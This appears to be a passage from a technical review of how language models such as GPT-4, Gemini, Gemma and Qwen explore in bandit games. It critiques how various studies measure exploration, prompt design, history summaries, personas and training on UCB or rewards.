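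The size of the weight supports the same conclusion. With a weight of −10.0, the softmax model values a long-abandoned machine about 115 points lower than one in constant use, although no payout in the game exceeds 100. This penalty represents a player who almost never returns to a machine after leaving it, and is hardly plausible as a distaste for uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues say that their algorithms also failed to explore effectively in this game. They are right, since UCB assumes fixed averages and its regret here was about 50% higher than people's. The negative weights for language models support a similar conclusion. Returning to neglected machines is the useful kind of exploration when payouts drift, and the models did little of it. GPT-4o-mini without reasoning is an extreme case. A plain softmax gave its actual choices an average probability of 36%, and adding the uncertainty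 term raised this to 94%, so one could predict nearly all its choices from which machines it had played recently.

Such choices could have several causes, though. The model might dislike uncertain options, repeat earlier choices out of habit, or explore according to how often it has tried each machine, as UCB does, because it assumes that payouts are fixed. That assumption is reasonable if the prompt doesn't mention the drift. Adding a sentence about drifting payouts to the prompt would help separate these explanations. If the model then returned more often to machines it had long left alone, its earlier avoidance would have come at least partly from wrongly assuming that payouts were fixed.

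Reasoning weakened the avoidance of uncertain machines in all five comparisons, though it never produced a preference for them, as measured by φ multiplied by β, the change in log-odds for each point of uncertainty. For GPT-4o-mini, this product went from −0.75 to −0.46 with reasoning. The bonus weight φ alone moved further below zero, from −8.0 to −10.5, because it is measured in points and the model's sensitivity to points, β, fell by half.

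### Fitting players with known rules first

Before fitting these models to a language model, researchers should fit them to simulated players whose rules are known, using the same game and number of rounds. The results show which values of φ are meaningful. Zhang and colleagues ran such a check in a 300-round game with two machines and fixed average payoffs, and found more problems than they acknowledge in their discussion.

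| Simulated player, 300 rounds | Inverse temperature β | Bonus weight φ |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.70 | 3.3 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.11 | −4.5 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.7 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.9 | 0.01 | 27.1 |
| UCB, small bonus | 0.84 | 1.8 |
| UCB, standard bonus | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| UCB, double the standard bonus | 0.36 | 0.9 |

The first four players ignore uncertainty, yet their bonus weights range from −4.5 to 27.1. The greedy player gets a higher weight than people had in the ten-round game. The highest weight comes from a player that picks at random in nine rounds out of ten. Its choices hardly respond to reward, so even a slight tendency becomes a large weight when converted into points.

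UCB correctly gets a positive weight in this game, but the weight falls by about half between the smallest bonus and the largest, even though the largest is 2.8 times as big. The larger bonus makes UCB choose the machine with the better average less often, and the softmax model fits much of this as noise, so β falls from 0.84 to 0.36. A lower β does not mean more random exploration here either, since UCB's choices are random only in ties.

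The greedy player's positive weight may come from its forced opening choices. Zhang and colleagues had every player try each machine once before following its rule. If the fit included those choices, the forced switch to an untried machine would look like strong information seeking, and the greedy play that followed would contain few switches to contradict that.

In the ten-round game, a Thompson sampler with the filter's beliefs should have a w₃ of 1 and no preference between more and less uncertain options, but the one that Zhang and colleagues simulated had a fitted w₃ of 0.18 and a w₂ of −0.32. Its beliefs differed from the filter's because it also had to estimate how variable the payouts were, and because it gave its starting estimate of zero as much weight as one payout. After one payout of 12, its estimate was 6, while the filter's was 10.9.

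These checks differ from parameter recovery, in which the analyst simulates players with the fitted model and tests whether refitting it to their choices recovers the parameter values used. Guo and Yu did this for their drift model, and the recovered values correlated with the true ones at 0.85 to 0.92. Good recovery shows that the data are sufficient to estimate the parameters of a player who follows the model, but not what those parameters mean for a player who follows some other rule.

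Parameter recovery can also vary with the parameters' values. Zhang and colleagues tested it only around the values found in humans, but several language models had bonus weights far outside that range. The researchers also proved that, under mild conditions, no two sets of parameters give the same choice probabilities. Like recovery, this guarantee applies only if the player follows the model.

Zhang's appendix contains inconsistencies that a tester should know about before using its values as a benchmark. One table lists epsilon-greedy's bonus weight in the drifting game as −0.8, and another lists it as −7.8. According to the appendix, the fit restricted the average w₁ to zero or above, but the value listed for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking is −0.36.

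Guiomar and colleagues checked their choice model more thoroughly in the button game described in the first section. They fitted it to the optimal player, whose rule they knew, and then changed one parameter at a time. Making the final answer less decisive increased only the losses from misreading the evidence, and making the choice of tests less responsive to the evidence increased only the losses from poor testing. They also had each fitted model play the game and compared its losses with those of the player it was fitted to. Across 38 players and conditions, the correlation was 0.95 for losses from misreading and 0.75 for losses from poor testing, so the model captures players' use of evidence better than their *gathering* of it.

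In the comparison, 46 people played 100 games each. They lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy through poor testing and 5.8 through misreading the results. Language models with extended reasoning lost more through poor testing (5.1 points) than through misreading the results (2.9). Extended reasoning did improve testing in some cases. Without it, GPT-5 chose which buttons to test almost regardless of the evidence, and by the end of a 15-round game the button it was testing had about a 25% chance of being the biased one. With extended reasoning, that chance rose to 61%, and the button GPT-5 finally named had an 80% chance of being the biased one.

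The drifting bandit may show the same imbalance, since reasoning brought total reward close to the human level but the models still rarely returned to options they had neglected. A tester can check for this without fitting a choice model by counting how often a player returns to a machine it has not tried for at least 20 rounds, then comparing that count with the counts for people, UCB and a greedy player on the same payouts.

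## How the prompt and the summary of past choices change exploration

A tester can change many things in a prompt besides a sentence about drifting payouts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave three language models the same bandit game under many different prompts.

The models were OpenAI's June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a compressed copy of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The main game was the five-button game from the first section, with payoff probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An easier game had four buttons, one paying with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. Most games lasted 100 rounds.

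Five features of the prompt could each take two forms, which makes 32 designs:

- The cover story was about pressing buttons or about choosing advertisements for a web page.
- The framing was neutral or hinted at the need to explore.
- The history was a list of all past rounds or a summarized history, which gives only counts and averages per arm.
- The model named one arm, or it gave a probability for each arm and the experimenters' program drew one.
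- The model answered at once or wrote out a chain of thought first.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature between 0 and 1 when the prompt asked for a single arm. GPT-3.5 played 20 games under each of 48 combinations of prompt and temperature, and Llama 2 played ten games under each of 32. GPT-4 cost about ten times as much to run as GPT-3.5, so it played only ten games under each of ten combinations in the main button game.

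### Settling too early and never settling

A game is a suffix failure if the player never presses the best button again after some early point. Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted the games in which the player never pressed the best button in the second half. A player who has stopped pressing the best button gets no new evidence about it, so a longer game would probably not help.

The opposite failure is near-uniform choice, in which the player presses all the buttons about equally often and never settles on the better ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured this by multiplying the least-pressed button's share of rounds by the number of buttons. This evenness score is 0 if the player leaves any button unpressed and 1 if the player presses all of them equally often. Random pressing scores about 0.74 over 100 rounds, because some button always comes up less often by chance.

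The table gives GPT-4's results in the main game. The temperature is zero unless stated otherwise, and "greedy rounds" are rounds where the player picked a button with the best average so far.

| Prompt or rule | Suffix failures | Evenness | Greedy rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainest prompt | 5 of 10 | 0.03 | 52% |
| Plainest, temperature 1 | 4 of 10 | 0.04 | 46% |
| Plainest, with probabilities as the answer | 0 of 10 | 0.41 | 45% |
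| Plainest, with chain of thought | 5 of 10 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Plainest, with summary | 6 of 10 | 0.07 | 99% |
| Plainest, with hint | 7 of 10 | 0.05 | 59% |
| Hint, summary and chain of thought | 3 of 10 | 0.09 | 93% |
| The same three, temperature 1 | 2 of 10 | 0.19 | 88% |
| The same three, with probabilities as the answer | 0 of 10 | 0.49 | 49% |
| The same three, with a reminder to reason | 0 of 10 | 0.33 | 69% |
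| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |

Only the prompt that repeated the request for a chain of thought at the end avoided both failures. Krishnamurthy and colleagues added this reminder because GPT-4 did not reliably write a chain of thought when only the opening instructions asked for one. The two prompts that asked for probabilities also prevented suffix failures, but their evenness scores were well above those of UCB and Thompson sampling. In longer games of 200 rounds, GPT-4 still spread its choices when asked for probabilities, and it earned clearly less than the two standard rules.

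Ten games are too few to rank the other prompts by suffix failures. A prompt that fails in 20% of games would have about an 11% chance of producing no failures in ten games. The share of greedy rounds is more informative, since it covers about 1,000 choices per prompt. Adding only the summary to the plainest prompt raised GPT-4's share of greedy rounds from 52% to 99%.

Ranking the prompts by reward would have been misleading. The two prompts with the highest median reward had suffix failures in four and three games out of ten. Under such prompts, GPT-4 tended either to find the best button early and stay with it or to abandon it almost completely, and the successful games kept the median reward high despite the failures. With the plainest prompt and 500 rounds, more than 60% of 20 games were suffix failures, and the loss of reward became clear.

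The easier game also makes failures to explore harder to detect, because a model can do well in it without exploring much. GPT-4 had no suffix failures in that game under any of nine button prompts, with three games per prompt, and under most of them it played much like the greedy rule. The greedy rule abandons the best button in 19% of easy games, yet its median reward is slightly higher than UCB's.

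### The same changes in weaker models

Llama 2 had suffix failures in 50% to 100% of games under every prompt. GPT-3.5 played 24 combinations in the main button game, enough to allow averages. The table gives the model's average rate of suffix failures across these combinations, without and with each feature.

| Feature | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Hint to explore | 51% | 39% |
| Summarized history | 37% | 53% |
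| Chain of thought | 35% | 55% |
| Temperature 1 instead of 0 | 71% | 32% |

The summary made GPT-3.5 worse in ten of twelve matched comparisons. With a summary and a temperature of zero, it picked the best-looking button in at least 95% of rounds when it named a single button, and it almost always left some button untried. Its failure rate of 85% under these prompts was higher than that of the greedy rule, which starts by trying every button once.

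A higher temperature reduced suffix failures, but partly by making choices more random. The two combinations without suffix failures scored 0.41 and 0.66 for evenness, and the second score is close to that of random pressing.

GPT-3.5 also failed in 85% of games with the hint, the summary and a chain of thought, which worked for GPT-4 but did not help the weaker model.

### How strong is the evidence for the summary?

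Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the successful prompt again in 40 games of 200 rounds, along with a version that replaced the summary with the full list. The suffix failure rate was 3% (one game) with the summary and 12% (five games) with the list. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise about one time in five.

The version with the list also had a higher median reward, and when it didn't fail, its play looked much like UCB's. The version with the summary switched buttons more often, as Thompson sampling does. These runs are consistent with a benefit from the summary but do not establish one, even for GPT-4. Krishnamurthy and colleagues reported the successful prompt only for the button story in the harder game.

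Work by Park and colleagues, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe, provides better support. In the same five-button game, GPT-4 and the later GPT-4o succeeded when the history gave more weight to results from buttons the model had been unlikely to choose. Without the weighting, GPT-4 chose more evenly among the buttons and GPT-4o had suffix failures. Processing the history before the model saw it helped here too, though the method was different.

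Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that language models may fail in settings where nobody can easily write the summary. If there are hundreds of options, or if the best option depends on the user, the player may have tried each option, or each pairing of option and user, only once or twice. A table of averages is then hardly shorter than the full list of past choices. Someone would first have to choose assumptions and fit a statistical model. They suggest that language models may need special training for such settings, which the next section covers.

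### One history in two forms

Suppose a player has made ten presses across five buttons. A raw history lists the results in order: blue 1, green 0, red 1, yellow 0, purple 0, blue 0, blue 1, red 0, blue 1, blue 0. A summarized history contains only the first three columns of this table. The other columns give each button's UCB total and the probability that Thompson sampling picks it, using the settings from the first section.

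| Button | Times pressed | Average reward | UCB total | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 5 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 38% |
| Red | 2 | 0.50 | 1.21 | 28% |
| Green | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 11% |
| Yellow | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 11% |
| Purple | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 11% |

To calculate the averages from the list, a model has to find the five blue results, add them and divide by five, then do the same for the other buttons. After 100 rounds, it has to do this across 100 lines. The summary includes the averages, so the model doesn't have to remember the results or do the arithmetic. The summary also names each button once, whereas half of the lines in the list name "blue". This should weaken any tendency to repeat the most frequent name, a tendency Binz and Schulz suspected in GPT-3.

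From the same summary, the greedy rule picks blue because it has the higher average, while UCB picks red because its average comes from only two presses and is less certain than blue's, which comes from five. The model still has to judge how much that uncertainty is worth with the rounds that remain. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to answer immediately from a summary, they mostly ignored the uncertainty and pressed the button with the highest average.

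A summary also loses the order of results. This does not matter when payoffs are fixed, but in a drifting bandit a good player most needs to know which results are recent, and a summary counts a win from two hundred rounds ago as much as one from the last round.

### Giving the model the exploration bonus

*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared a raw list of past choices, a summary, and a summary that also gave each arm's UCB bonus. Given the bonus, the model only has to add it to each arm's average and pick the arm with the highest total.

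They tested two small open models from Google, Gemma 2B and 9B, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro in 16 bandit games. Each game had 5 or 20 arms, which represented either videos or clothes, and gave either win-or-lose or continuous rewards. Each model played every game 30 times. A player's win rate is the percentage of its comparisons with other players in which it earned more by a statistically significant margin.

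| History in the prompt | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw list | 7.6% | 10.5% | 27.7% | 45.5% |
| Summary | 10.5% | 5.3% | 34.8% | 60.0% |
| Summary with UCB bonus | 4.9% | 4.1% | 32.2% | 59.6% |

The summary helped the two larger models, but adding the bonus to it brought no further improvement on average. UCB itself had a win rate of 90.6%, so even Gemini 1.5 Pro cannot have consistently added each option's "exploration bonus" to its "exploitation value" and picked the highest total. This may be because the prompts that Nie and colleagues print label the two numbers but do not tell the model to add them.

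The bonus made a large difference when the best choice depended on the user. In two games about recommending films, an outside program fitted a regression and gave the model an estimated reward and a bonus for each film. Gemini 1.5 Pro's win rate rose from 7.1% with the raw list to 64.3%, and Flash's rose from zero to 46.4%. This fits the warning from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, because the models did badly until the program did the statistics for them.

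Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, also found that summaries and tools helped models without built-in reasoning make better use of past results on medium-difficulty tasks. All the models they studied still did worse than a simple linear regression, even when the true relationship was not linear.

Nie and colleagues also used the evenness score, and took a high early value followed by a fall as a sign of good exploration. The score can mislead because it falls automatically once a player stops trying some arm. Multiplying it by the number of rounds gives a quantity proportional to the number of times the player has tried the least-used arm. From round 100 to round 1,000, this quantity rose by 86% for UCB, 33% for Gemini 1.5 Pro with a summary and 8% for Flash. Pro tried the arms almost as evenly as UCB early on, then largely stopped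 trying the least-used arm. In the last 250 rounds, it picked the best arm about 25% of the time, compared with 72% for UCB.

### Ages and moods

Other experiments changed the model's persona without altering the history of past choices. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, had Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, play ten-round games with two arms. The prompt contained the phrase "If you were a" followed by a persona, such as a 4-year-old. For each age, the model played 2,000 games under each of six wordings.

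Average reward rose with the persona's age up to 20 and did not change significantly from 20 to 60. In a probit model like the one in the previous section, but without the term for total uncertainty, the weight on value rose with age up to 20 and the weight on relative uncertainty fell. Salewski and colleagues compare this with findings that children use more directed exploration than adults.

The comparison holds only if the weight on uncertainty was positive. A model that avoids uncertain arms has a negative weight. If its choices only become less noisy, its value weight rises and its uncertainty weight falls further below zero, which would produce both trends without any change in directed exploration. A tester should therefore report the weights for each persona as well as the trend.

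In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) put an unrelated text before the game. They asked text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, to write about 100 words on something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or a fact it knew. They generated three texts of each kind. The model then played 200 ten-round games at temperature zero after each text.

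The model earned more after the happy texts than after the anxious ones. Its weight on relative uncertainty was 0.11 lower (p = 0.02), which indicates less directed exploration. Its weight on value was 0.69 higher, and its weight on value divided by total uncertainty was 0.99 lower. Coda-Forno and colleagues interpret the last change as less random exploration, but the two value weights together determine how closely choices follow value. After one play of each machine, total uncertainty is about 1.4, so the changes in these two weights cancel out almost exactly. The happy texts seem to have changed when the model's choices were noisy more than how noisy they were overall.

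The number of games also makes this evidence look stronger than it is. There were only three happy and three anxious texts, and they may have differed in topic or style as well as mood. If each text counts as one observation, a permutation test comparing the two groups cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.1. To make a claim about anxiety, a tester needs dozens of texts, with fewer games for each.

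These results also matter to testers who never mention feelings, because a system prompt, an earlier conversation or an assigned role may change how a model explores even if it has nothing to do with the payoffs. Zhang and colleagues also assigned a persona when they told the model it was "a real human agent".

### Newer models

Several recent experiments start from a version of the prompt that worked for GPT-4. *DORA Explorer* (2026) addresses the model as "a bandit algorithm" and lists how often it has pressed each coloured button and the average reward from each. Austin and colleagues also adapted the successful prompt and gave their models average rewards instead of a raw list. Their main results therefore show how newer models play with this help, and show little about how those models would handle a raw list.

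Even with this help, the cover story still affects some models, such as OLMo-3.1-32B, which explored little unless told that the task was a bandit. In Austin and colleagues' games with meaningless labels and noise-free payouts, OLMo's regret was 0.29 in the bandit story and 0.47 in stories about a farm and a clothing shop, close to the 0.50 expected from picking at random. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15 in all three stories, the same as UCB. Because the payouts had no noise, trying each arm once was enough to find the best, so Gemini's result shows that it tried the arms but not that it can weigh uncertain averages.

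The sign of the rewards also affects exploration. Austin and colleagues replaced average payouts of 75, 50 and 25 points with −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the arms stayed the same, but the models explored much more. Austin and colleagues suggest that models judge a reward against the scale they expect from their training data, so they treat a negative reward as bad even when it is the best available.

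Early settling also persists. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models repeatedly chose which of several other agents to give a task to. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models, but it often ended up choosing a particular agent almost always or almost never. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in its games with the plainest prompt.

One apparent success with a raw list is unreliable. *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) reports that the small model Qwen3-4B picked the better of two machines 89.2% of the time from a plain verbal history. But this figure equals the model's 11,150 wins divided by 12,500 rounds, and even choosing the better machine every time would win only about 65% of rounds. The paper also reports 31.8% for random choice, which should be about 50% with two machines.

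### Advice to explore

A statement such as "GPT-4 does not explore" is incomplete because the result depends on the prompt as well as the model. In the same game, GPT-4's suffix failures ranged from none to seven in ten depending on the prompt, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each failed in half of their games with the plainest prompt at temperature zero. A report should therefore give the full wording of the prompt, the form of the history and the temperature. Comparing models requires several prompts, since the best prompt for one model may be a poor one for another. Loya and colleagues' tests of prompt variants on the horizon task support the same advice.

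Small differences in how a prompt words the goal can affect regret. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, told models to maximize reward either "by pulling the arm" with the highest probability of success or "by finding out which arm" had the highest probability. The second wording lowered regret, and GPT-4 did best with it. Sasso and colleagues conclude that models often fail to infer the need to explore unless the prompt states it. But the first wording reads almost like an instruction to exploit, so it is not a neutral baseline. The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, are also old.

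A neutral prompt tests whether a model explores by default. A prompt that recommends exploring is a fair test of whether the model can follow that advice, but not of its own disposition to explore. The bandit prompts that Nie and colleagues print all include the advice that a good strategy must balance exploration and exploitation, so their results concern ability. For a comparison with people, the model should get the same instructions they did. Players of the horizon task were told about the payoffs but not advised to explore.

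The hint in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' successful prompt is harder to classify. As printed, it is the opening words "You are a bandit algorithm", which do not mention exploring. It may have prompted GPT-4 to recall textbook methods. If so, the result shows that GPT-4 could use those methods once the prompt identified the task as a bandit problem.

To check whether a model is simply obeying advice to explore, a tester can give the same advice at both horizons of the horizon task. A model that simply obeys will pick the less-seen machine as often with one choice left as with six. If it picks that machine more often with six left, it is adjusting to the value of information, which the advice alone does not explain.

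## Why models settle too early, and what reduces it

Every good bandit player ends up exploiting, so a long run of identical choices does not prove that a model stopped exploring too soon. To judge that, a tester needs to compare the model's results with those of a player that never explores and a player that explores well in the same games.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the greedy rule and UCB on 64 five-armed games of 300 rounds. Both rules averaged 0.91 points per round over the first 50 rounds. Over all 300, UCB averaged 1.04 and the greedy rule 1.01. UCB picked the arm that looked best at the time in 95% of rounds, and the greedy rule did so in 98%. The two rules are almost the same by these measures, but the greedy rule never picked the best arm in the second half of 16 games, compared with three games for UCB.

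Averages hide this difference because the games that go well raise them, as they did for GPT-4. A tester should therefore plot how the share of rounds spent on the best arm is distributed across games. The plot has a single peak towards the high end if the player explores enough, and two peaks, near 100% and near zero, if the player settles too early.

### Two peers and fifty questions

Language models produced such peaks in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*. In the simplest experiment, a model gives 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to peer A or peer B. A program simulates both peers, with A answering correctly with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5. Before each choice, the prompt lists how often the model has asked each peer and how often that peer was right. It also includes a reminder that a peer with few attempts may be underexplored. Qwen2.5-7B (a small open model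 from Alibaba), GPT-4 and GPT-5 each completed 30 runs.

UCB's runs formed a single cluster, in which it asked A most of the questions. The models' runs clustered at two extremes, where the model asked one peer nearly all 50 questions, in some runs the worse one.

A model can explore well and still end up with B. The peers are so similar that even a player who asked each one 25 questions would see B ahead in about one run in five. A clearer sign of poor exploration is that the models committed to a peer on little evidence, usually within the first few rounds.

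The researchers did not run the greedy rule in this experiment, but its early choices can be calculated. Suppose it starts by asking each peer once. With probability 0.3, A is right and B is wrong. B's success rate is then zero and A's will always be above zero, so A gets all the remaining questions. With probability 0.2, the reverse happens and B gets them. Half of all runs are therefore decided after two questions, and in two-fifths of those the rule settles on the worse peer. A greedy player would produce the same two peaks as the models.

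Greediness alone does not explain why Qwen often sent nearly every question to A even when A was right only 10% of the time and B 50%. A greedy rule that had tried both peers would settle on A in at most 18% of such runs. The prompt names A first, so a position or label bias is a more likely cause than the overreaction to early results that the researchers propose. Swapping the peers would have tested for this bias.

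GPT-5 also settled early in a more realistic setting. When four models could consult one another on hard science questions, GPT-5 chose the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions.

### Greediness

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* tests three explanations for early settling: greediness, copying the most frequent action, and failing to act on a rule the model can state. The researchers used Google's open Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The games had 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons and lasted 50 rounds. In the main version, each button's average payout was between 0 and 1, and single payouts varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The prompt gave the history as a raw list and asked for a short chain of thought.

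The researchers measured greediness by the share of buttons a model pressed at least once, averaged over 64 games. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40% of them and the two larger models tried 65%. Without a chain of thought, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest model tried no more than 45%. The share hardly rose after the tenth round, because the models kept returning to the best of the few buttons they had already tried.

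Labels also made a difference here. When numbers replaced the colours, the 27B model tried almost 90% of ten options and 60% of twenty. The researchers say the same trends hold in this version, but the increase is large. Numbers have a natural order, which may make it easier to go through them one by one.

Leaving buttons untried can be a reasonable policy in a short game. In the 20-button games, the untrained 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB, which the researchers reasonably attribute to the games lasting only 50 rounds. UCB spends the first 20 rounds pressing each button once. This adds about 9 points of regret on average, and one noisy payout is a poor guide to a button's average when all the averages lie between 0 and 1.

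Another experiment gives better evidence that the models lacked information rather than the ability to use it. Forcing every model to try each button once reduced regret more than any other change the researchers tested, and brought the 27B model close to UCB. This doesn't show that the model would have explored enough after those first presses, since the greedy rule in Chen and colleagues' games also started by trying every arm and matched UCB's reward after 50 rounds.

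### Copying the most frequent action

A model may also repeat an action because its name appears so often in the prompt. To separate this from greediness, the researchers wrote the histories themselves. They started with 2 to 10 random rounds of a ten-button game, repeated the last round up to 100 times, and measured the probability the model gave to each button. They called a choice "greedy" if it had the best average in the history and "frequent" if it was the most common. A button that was both counted as greedy, so whenever a choice was labeled frequent, another button had a better average.

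The 2B model made the frequent choice up to 96% of the time and became more certain as the repetitions increased. The 27B model made it only 14% of the time and mostly chose greedily instead. Copying therefore seems to be mainly a weakness of small models, while greediness remains in larger ones.

The researchers suggest that frequency bias comes from pretraining, as Binz and Schulz suspected of GPT-3, but neither team tested this by changing the training. The Gemma2 experiment also used only about five histories for each repeated button.

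In a real game, greedy choice and copying frequent names can reinforce each other. A greedy player presses one button several times, so that button's name dominates the list of past plays, and a model that copies frequent names keeps pressing it after its payouts fall. Giving the model the same past play once as a list and once as a summary would show how much of the repetition comes from copying.

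### Stating the rule and not following it

Gemma2 27B often worked out which button UCB would pick and then pressed another, as it did when it wrote out UCB's formula and pressed the familiar green button. The researchers gave the model the same instructions in 64 games and counted its reasoning as correct if the button with the highest calculated value was the right one. Its reasoning was correct in 87% of rounds (89% according to the appendix). In those rounds, it picked UCB's button only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice instead 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction).

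This is the paper's "knowing-doing gap". A choice counted as greedy if it had the highest UCB value among the buttons already tried, but not the highest overall. Once a player has tried every button, the highest value among the tried buttons is also the highest overall. All the greedy choices therefore came from rounds in which at least one button was still untried, and UCB gives an untried button an infinite value.

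The gap therefore arises mostly because the model fails to press new buttons. This also makes the 87% less impressive, because in those rounds the model only had to write "infinity" next to an untried button. It may have copied that value from the textbook rule without treating it as a number to compare with the others. A tester could check this by replacing infinity with a large finite value, such as 100. The rounds are also not independent, because a model that avoids one button for a whole game can repeat the same error up to 50 times.

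The delegation study points to a different weakness. In a version where the peers were right 60% and 40% of the time, the researchers counted a run as locked in if Qwen2.5-7B chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. This happened in 50% of runs with the ordinary prompt and 23% when the prompt contained the UCB formula. When a program calculated the scores and Qwen only had to choose, it never happened. Here the model acted on the right scores when it had them, and its difficulty was in calculating them. (The regrets published with these rates go up to 20 points, but always asking the worse peer for 50 rounds would cost only 10, so these games were probably longer.)

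The two results come from different models and prompts, so they do not contradict each other. They suggest locating the fault by giving a model the UCB formula, then the computed scores, and seeing which one changes its choices. If a model follows the computed scores, it can carry out UCB, but this does not show whether it would seek information unprompted.

### Training on rewards

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of answers that earned reward. In the Gemma2 study, the researchers used it to train the 2B and 9B models on bandit games, with reasoning that the models wrote themselves. Regret fell for both models. In games with ten buttons, the share of buttons that the 2B model tried fell at first, then rose to 12 percentage points above its level before training. With 20 buttons, the share rose by 13 points.

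The researchers tested the trained models at a sampling temperature of zero, so the extra coverage did not come from sampling noise. It could still come from either a preference for untried buttons or less regular wandering, and the frequency test does not distinguish between the two. In histories with few repetitions, training cut frequent choices from 70% to 35%, but greedy choices rose only from 22% to 30%. Most of the shift was to buttons that were neither frequent nor greedy, and the published categories do not show whether the model had tried those buttons before.

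One variant of the training explicitly rewarded exploration by giving the model an extra point the first time it pressed each button in a game, a large bonus when average payouts lie between 0 and 1. Coverage rose to 70%, compared with 50% after ordinary training, and regret fell further. This teaches a form of directed exploration, since only untried buttons earn the bonus. But the bonus was the same in every round, so it would also reward trying a new button on the last press, when the information is useless.

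Reasoning mattered for the training too. Without a chain of thought, the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained one that used it. Raising the reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought the 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model.

### Training on the moves of an algorithm

Another approach is to train the model to imitate UCB. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on games played by UCB, so that it learned to predict the next choice from the game's history. When the model was given a raw list of past rounds, fine-tuning raised its win rate from 27.7% to 65.6%. That was higher than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro's best result without fine-tuning, but well below UCB's win rate.

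Fine-tuning on a hard 20-arm game gave the 65.6%, while fine-tuning on an easy five-arm game gave 54.5%. The format mattered more than the choice of training game. When both training and testing used summaries, Flash reached only 28.3%, which is worse than with a summary and no training. Putting five of UCB's games in the prompt as examples, without any training, raised Flash to 50.2% but did not help Pro.

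This method is designed to make the model imitate an algorithm. A win rate cannot show whether the model learned to value uncertainty, but Nie and colleagues also fitted curves to regret over time. If a player often settles on a bad arm, its average regret keeps rising in a straight line. The curve flattened for the fine-tuned Flash models, which suggests that they seldom settled on a bad arm.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 50-round games, using summarized histories, and examined the trained models' choices more closely. One version learned from UCB's calculations written out in full. The others learned by reinforcement, with a reward based on the payouts, the chosen arm's true average, or whether the choice matched UCB's. The table shows the 7B model's results over 300 rounds in the 64 games.

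| Player | Reward per round, first 50 | Reward per round, all 300 | Rounds on best-looking arm | Games with best arm abandoned by halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 98.3% | 16 |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 95.4% | 3 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 85.2% | 0 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.55 | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0 |
| Qwen, UCB's calculations | 0.92 | 1.05 | 95.5% | 4 |
| Qwen, rewarded by payouts | 0.81 | 1.01 | 91.7% | 3 |
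| Qwen, rewarded by true averages | 0.84 | 1.01 | 95.8% | 4 |
| Qwen, rewarded for matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 97.0% | 6 |

Every kind of training raised the reward and made the model greedier. The untrained model never settled on any arm, so it never abandoned the best one. After training, it chose the best arm in nearly every round of some games and in very few rounds of the others.

Chen and colleagues conclude that trained models are more prone to early failure than both the untrained model and UCB. The comparison with the untrained model has some support, since six failures against none would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The evidence for the comparison with UCB is weak, because two equally good players would differ by at least as much as six failures against three in about half of such experiments.

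Rewarding a model for matching UCB's choices can fail to teach it UCB's exploration. In the first 50 rounds, UCB picks the best-looking arm 83% of the time, so a model that always picks that arm gets most of the reward without learning anything about uncertainty.

The model's written reasoning shows that it learned a modified version of UCB, which it used in 98% of its answers. The standard bonus that Chen and colleagues used is 0.5 × √(log t / n), where t is the round and n is the number of times the player has tried the arm. The model replaced log t with log(n + 1). For an arm tried once, the standard bonus rises from 0.99 points in round 50 to 1.19 in round 300, so UCB eventually goes back to it. The model's bonus for the same arm stays at 0.42 points, however long the game lasts. The model's arithmetic was also unreliable, and when it departed from its own formula, it chose greedily more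 than 86% of the time.

A rule can still work if its bonus does not grow with time. In win-or-lose games, the model produced another version, with a bonus of C/√n. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a UCB rule of the same form, and it rarely failed in their games. The size of the bonus matters as well as its formula.

Models trained on written calculations matched UCB's choices more closely, but they were less reliable in games that differed from their training. Calculation errors rose sharply in round 51, just past the length of the training games. A model trained only on win-or-lose games made systematic mistakes when rewards were negative.

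Training therefore had different effects on the two groups' models. Gemma2 2B, which had explored too little, began trying more buttons, while Qwen2.5-7B, which had chosen too noisily, became more consistent. Either change can lower regret, so a tester who reports only regret cannot say whether training added exploration or removed noise.

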